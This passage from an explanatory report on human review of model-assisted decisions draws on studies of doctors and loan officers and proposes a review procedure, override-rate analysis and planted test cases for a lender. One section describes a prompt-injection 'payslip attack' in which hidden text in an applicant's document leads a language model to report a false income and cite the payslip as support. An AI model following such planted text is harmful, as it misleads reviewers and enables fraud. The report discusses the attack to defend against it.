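Doctors were better at catching a wrong answer when the model's sources didn't seem to support it. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to. The numbers are small, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be chance.

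*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar weakness among experts who estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, the expert first disagreed with the advice and then switched to it. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

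*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors saw an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both approaches led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but the doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

### Loan officers who overrule a model

Lending has been studied in the field as well as in experiments. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company fully automated its loan decisions from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back. Its model now recommends an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

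Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers lent more than the model recommended and at lower interest rates, averaging 14.5% instead of 18.2%. The average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 under the model's terms. But in about 43% of loans, the officer's changes reduced the profit.

The estimate assumes that a borrower would have been just as likely to default under the model's terms, and much of the officers' advantage comes from lending larger amounts. The reasons this advantage varied between loans are more useful than the average. Officers added more value when their notes recorded facts the model lacked, such as support from a borrower's family or an explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or worked at peak hours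 or around holidays.

In July 2024 the company began to judge officers partly on how their loans performed. After that, personal ties and approval targets did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the model did more.

A randomised experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) gives firmer evidence that some discretion helps. Among companies that sell to other businesses on credit, they let half depart further from a machine's recommendation. Chen and colleagues report that the extra discretion reduced credit risk on average, especially for private customers without social media accounts. The machine may have had less information about those customers.

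### The case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that they fail to help and also do harm. Green first cites evidence that people are bad at judging a model's output and often override it in the wrong cases. For example, judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

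Green makes the larger point that requiring oversight can lead people to accept a bad system. Legislators who don't trust a model to decide alone can permit it on condition that a person checks its decisions, and then nobody has to show that the model is good enough or that the checks work. Better reviewers wouldn't fully answer this objection, because they would make it even easier to defend a system that nobody should use.

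The reviewer may also take the blame. Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective was among those disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

A stronger claim is that review makes decisions worse whenever the model is better than the reviewer. Suppose the lender's default-risk model decides 1,000 applications and gets 80 wrong. An officer who checks all of them catches 70% of the wrong decisions, which is 56, and reverses 10% of the right ones, which is 92. The number of wrong decisions rises from 80 to 116. The officer's review would help only if it reversed no more than 6% of the right decisions. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also rejected more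 right answers than they caught wrong ones.

But this claim is too broad. If the same officer checks 1,000 cases in which the model is wrong 30% of the time, the number of wrong decisions falls from 300 to 160. A reviewer who is worse than the model overall can therefore still improve decisions in the uncertain cases, which is the reason for a review band. The calculation also counts every mistake equally, but a lender may accept several unnecessary approvals to avoid one wrongly closed account.

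### What a reviewer can add

Most of the evidence against reviewers comes from experiments in which the person and the model had the same information. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately designed theirs this way. Such experiments measure who makes better use of a fixed set of facts, and a good model will often do better. But a reviewer at a lender can also gather new information. In Michigan, 15% of the reversals in the interim count happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. The Chinese loan officers' notes also support this.

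A hearing also matters to the person concerned. A customer with a frozen account may want to explain why a payment to a builder was genuine, and a score can't reflect that explanation. In Michigan, claimants who appealed often presented facts at the hearing that the agency had never received. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. A hearing still has some value if the decision stands, because the customer learns the reason from somebody who has listened. The customer loses this benefit if the reviewer never contacts them.

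*Better together* (2025), an article on the EU's AI Act, argues, as a third defence of oversight, that it creates accountability by assigning responsibility to a natural person. The Detroit case shows how this can go wrong if that person is a junior employee. It can also go wrong when responsibility is spread across many people, as in Michigan, where claimants waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement (University of Michigan, 2024). *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that a divided appeals court sharply criticised the system but held that the agency's leaders need not face a jury.

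The lender can avoid both problems by naming two people. The loan officer answers for examining the case properly. A senior manager answers for the model, the threshold and the time officers get, and signs a written justification before the model goes into use. Green proposes something similar for governments. Before using an algorithm, they would have to publish evidence that both it and any human oversight work, and get public approval. Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions altogether.

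### A review procedure for the lender

The evidence suggests keeping the officer's judgement separate from the model's for as long as possible. For a loan application in the review band, the lender could proceed like this:

1. Software shows the officer the application and the original documents, but not the score or anything the language model wrote.
2. The officer records the applicant's income, a provisional decision and a reason.
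3. Software then shows the score, its main factors and the figures in the form, and marks any figure that differs from the officer's.
4. If a missing fact could change the result, the officer contacts the applicant.
5. The officer makes the final decision and records a reason, whether or not it matches the model's recommendation.
6. If the applicant objects, a different officer starts again from the first step, with any new evidence and without seeing the first officer's conclusion.

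*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding before seeing a recommendation reduced over-reliance. Some over-reliance is still likely, since the doctors and the tumour experts also recorded their own answers first and still gave up some correct ones. But recording the first decision lets the lender see how often its officers change their minds after seeing the score, and whether they were right to. For a suspicious payment, where the analyst has only a few minutes, a one-line provisional decision is enough.

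The officer needs authority to reverse the decision without asking anyone. Agreeing and disagreeing should also take equal effort, so the fifth step requires a reason for both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. If an officer has to fill in a page to disagree but can agree with one click, the lender is encouraging agreement.

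If the six-step procedure takes 25 minutes, not counting appeals, an officer can review about 16 applications in a seven-hour day. A manager who sets a target of 40 leaves about ten minutes for each, and the officer will probably skip the documents or the phone call. The ICO's *Human review* guidance calls for a manageable caseload, proper training, and reviewers independent enough to influence senior decisions. The Chinese data suggest that the lender should also avoid setting approval targets for officers and keep the hardest cases away from the busiest hours.

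A recorded reason should name a fact and where the officer found it. "Income confirmed by salary deposits in March, April and May" lets a colleague check the decision, while "agree with score" doesn't. The same applies to the reasons the software gives the officer. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust a model more even when it was wrong, but *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance if checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. For example, an officer who looks at the payslip can easily check a note that the income appears at the bottom right.

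The ICO also advises having a way to recheck a reviewer's past decisions, for example if one officer turns out to be making bad ones. The lender should keep the provisional decisions for this purpose. It shouldn't automatically use officers' overrides to retrain the default-risk model, because a prejudice that affects a few hundred reviewed cases could then affect every applicant.

### Why the officer must open the original documents

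Suppose the lender still uses its original language model, and the payslip attack has put an income of 5,100 in the form instead of 2,100. The language model also writes in the case summary that the payslip on page 1 confirms an income of 5,100. The default-risk model calculates a good score from the form.

An officer who reviews the case from the summary sees three items that agree. All three depend on one reading of one document by a model that the applicant has hijacked, so their agreement is no evidence that they are correct. The reference to page 1 adds to the risk, because it looks like the kind of supporting source that led the doctors to accept wrong answers. The officer approves the loan, and the file records that a person has checked it, which makes another review less likely.

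Opening the payslip breaks this chain because the officer then sees the printed figure of 2,100. The software has to show the page as a picture, as it would look on paper. If it shows the extracted text instead, the hidden line will appear among the ordinary contents and may look genuine. The officer also should not leave the comparison to a second language model.

The order of the steps also matters, because an officer who has already read "5,100" in a summary may only glance at the payslip to confirm it. If officers have to write down the income before seeing the summary, they must find the number on the payslip themselves. The software then compares the two figures, so catching a difference doesn't depend on the officer noticing it.

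The stripped-down document reader would no longer write a free-text summary, but it could still pass on a false income. The officer therefore needs the original documents in that design too. The originals don't replace the independent check on income, which can also catch a forged payslip.

### Why the override rate proves little

Managers often judge human review by the override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer doesn't follow the model's recommendation. Regulators treat a very low rate as a warning sign, since it can mean that reviewers approve everything without looking. Green points out that raising the rate doesn't help if reviewers override the wrong cases.

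The table shows four invented officers who each review 1,000 applications, of which the model has decided 80 wrongly.

| Officer | Override rate | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions reversed | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| B | 5% | 5 | 45 | 120 |
| C | 0% | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| D | 14.8% | 56 | 92 | 116 |

Officers A and B have the same override rate, but A halves the number of wrong decisions and B raises it by half. Officer C, who does nothing, gets a better result than B or D. If the model had made only five mistakes, an officer who corrected all five and changed nothing else would have had an override rate of 0.5%, which might look like negligence.

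Evidence from real lenders is mixed on whether loan officers should follow automated recommendations. *Gender and Credit Risk*, a study of nearly half a million loans, found that women officers followed the system's recommendations more often than men, and that about 15% fewer of their loans fell into arrears at the same risk score. This is only a correlation, since women and men may differ in other ways. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's advice. Given this mixed evidence, neither more nor fewer overrides is a sensible target in itself.

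A sudden change in the disagreement rate is still worth investigating. If an officer's rate falls from 8% to 1% in a month, the model may have improved, the officer may have too many cases, or someone may have changed the form so that disagreeing takes longer.

### Planted cases with known answers

The lender can fill in the middle columns of that table for its real officers only if it knows which decisions were right, and it seldom knows this for refused applicants. It can instead mix invented cases with known answers into the officers' ordinary work. The ICO suggests a version of this called mystery shopping, in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

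For loans, the tester should build cases in which the lender's own rules and the facts in the file determine the correct decision. In one, the form might show an income of 5,100 and the payslip 2,100, with a summary that confidently repeats the form's figure. In another, a low score might depend on a debt that an attached letter proves the applicant has repaid. Half of the planted cases should have a correct recommendation, since otherwise an officer could get a perfect score by overriding every recommendation. Officers should know that planted cases exist, but not which ones. The lender should isolate these cases as it does its other test applications.

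Suppose an officer receives 60 planted cases in a year, catches 21 of the 30 wrong recommendations and reverses 3 of the 30 right ones, the same rates as officer D. With only 30 wrong recommendations to measure from, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. The lender should therefore combine the whole team's results before drawing conclusions about the procedure, and collect more cases before drawing conclusions about one person.

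The lender can learn sooner from the types of mistake officers make. If most officers miss the payslip with the false summary, they probably aren't opening the documents, and the lender should check how much time they have. If they miss cases in which the software spread a salary over the wrong months, as happened in Michigan, they need the raw payment dates on the screen.

The lender should also run the planted cases through the model without an officer and compare the results, weighting each type of case by its share of real work. If the officers make decisions worse even in the review band, more training may help, but the lender should first check whether they have any information that the model lacks. If they don't, it should give them some, narrow the band, or have them spend the time on customers who object. If the model makes too many mistakes to be used without review, and the reviewers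 don't catch them, the lender should stop using it until it is fixed.
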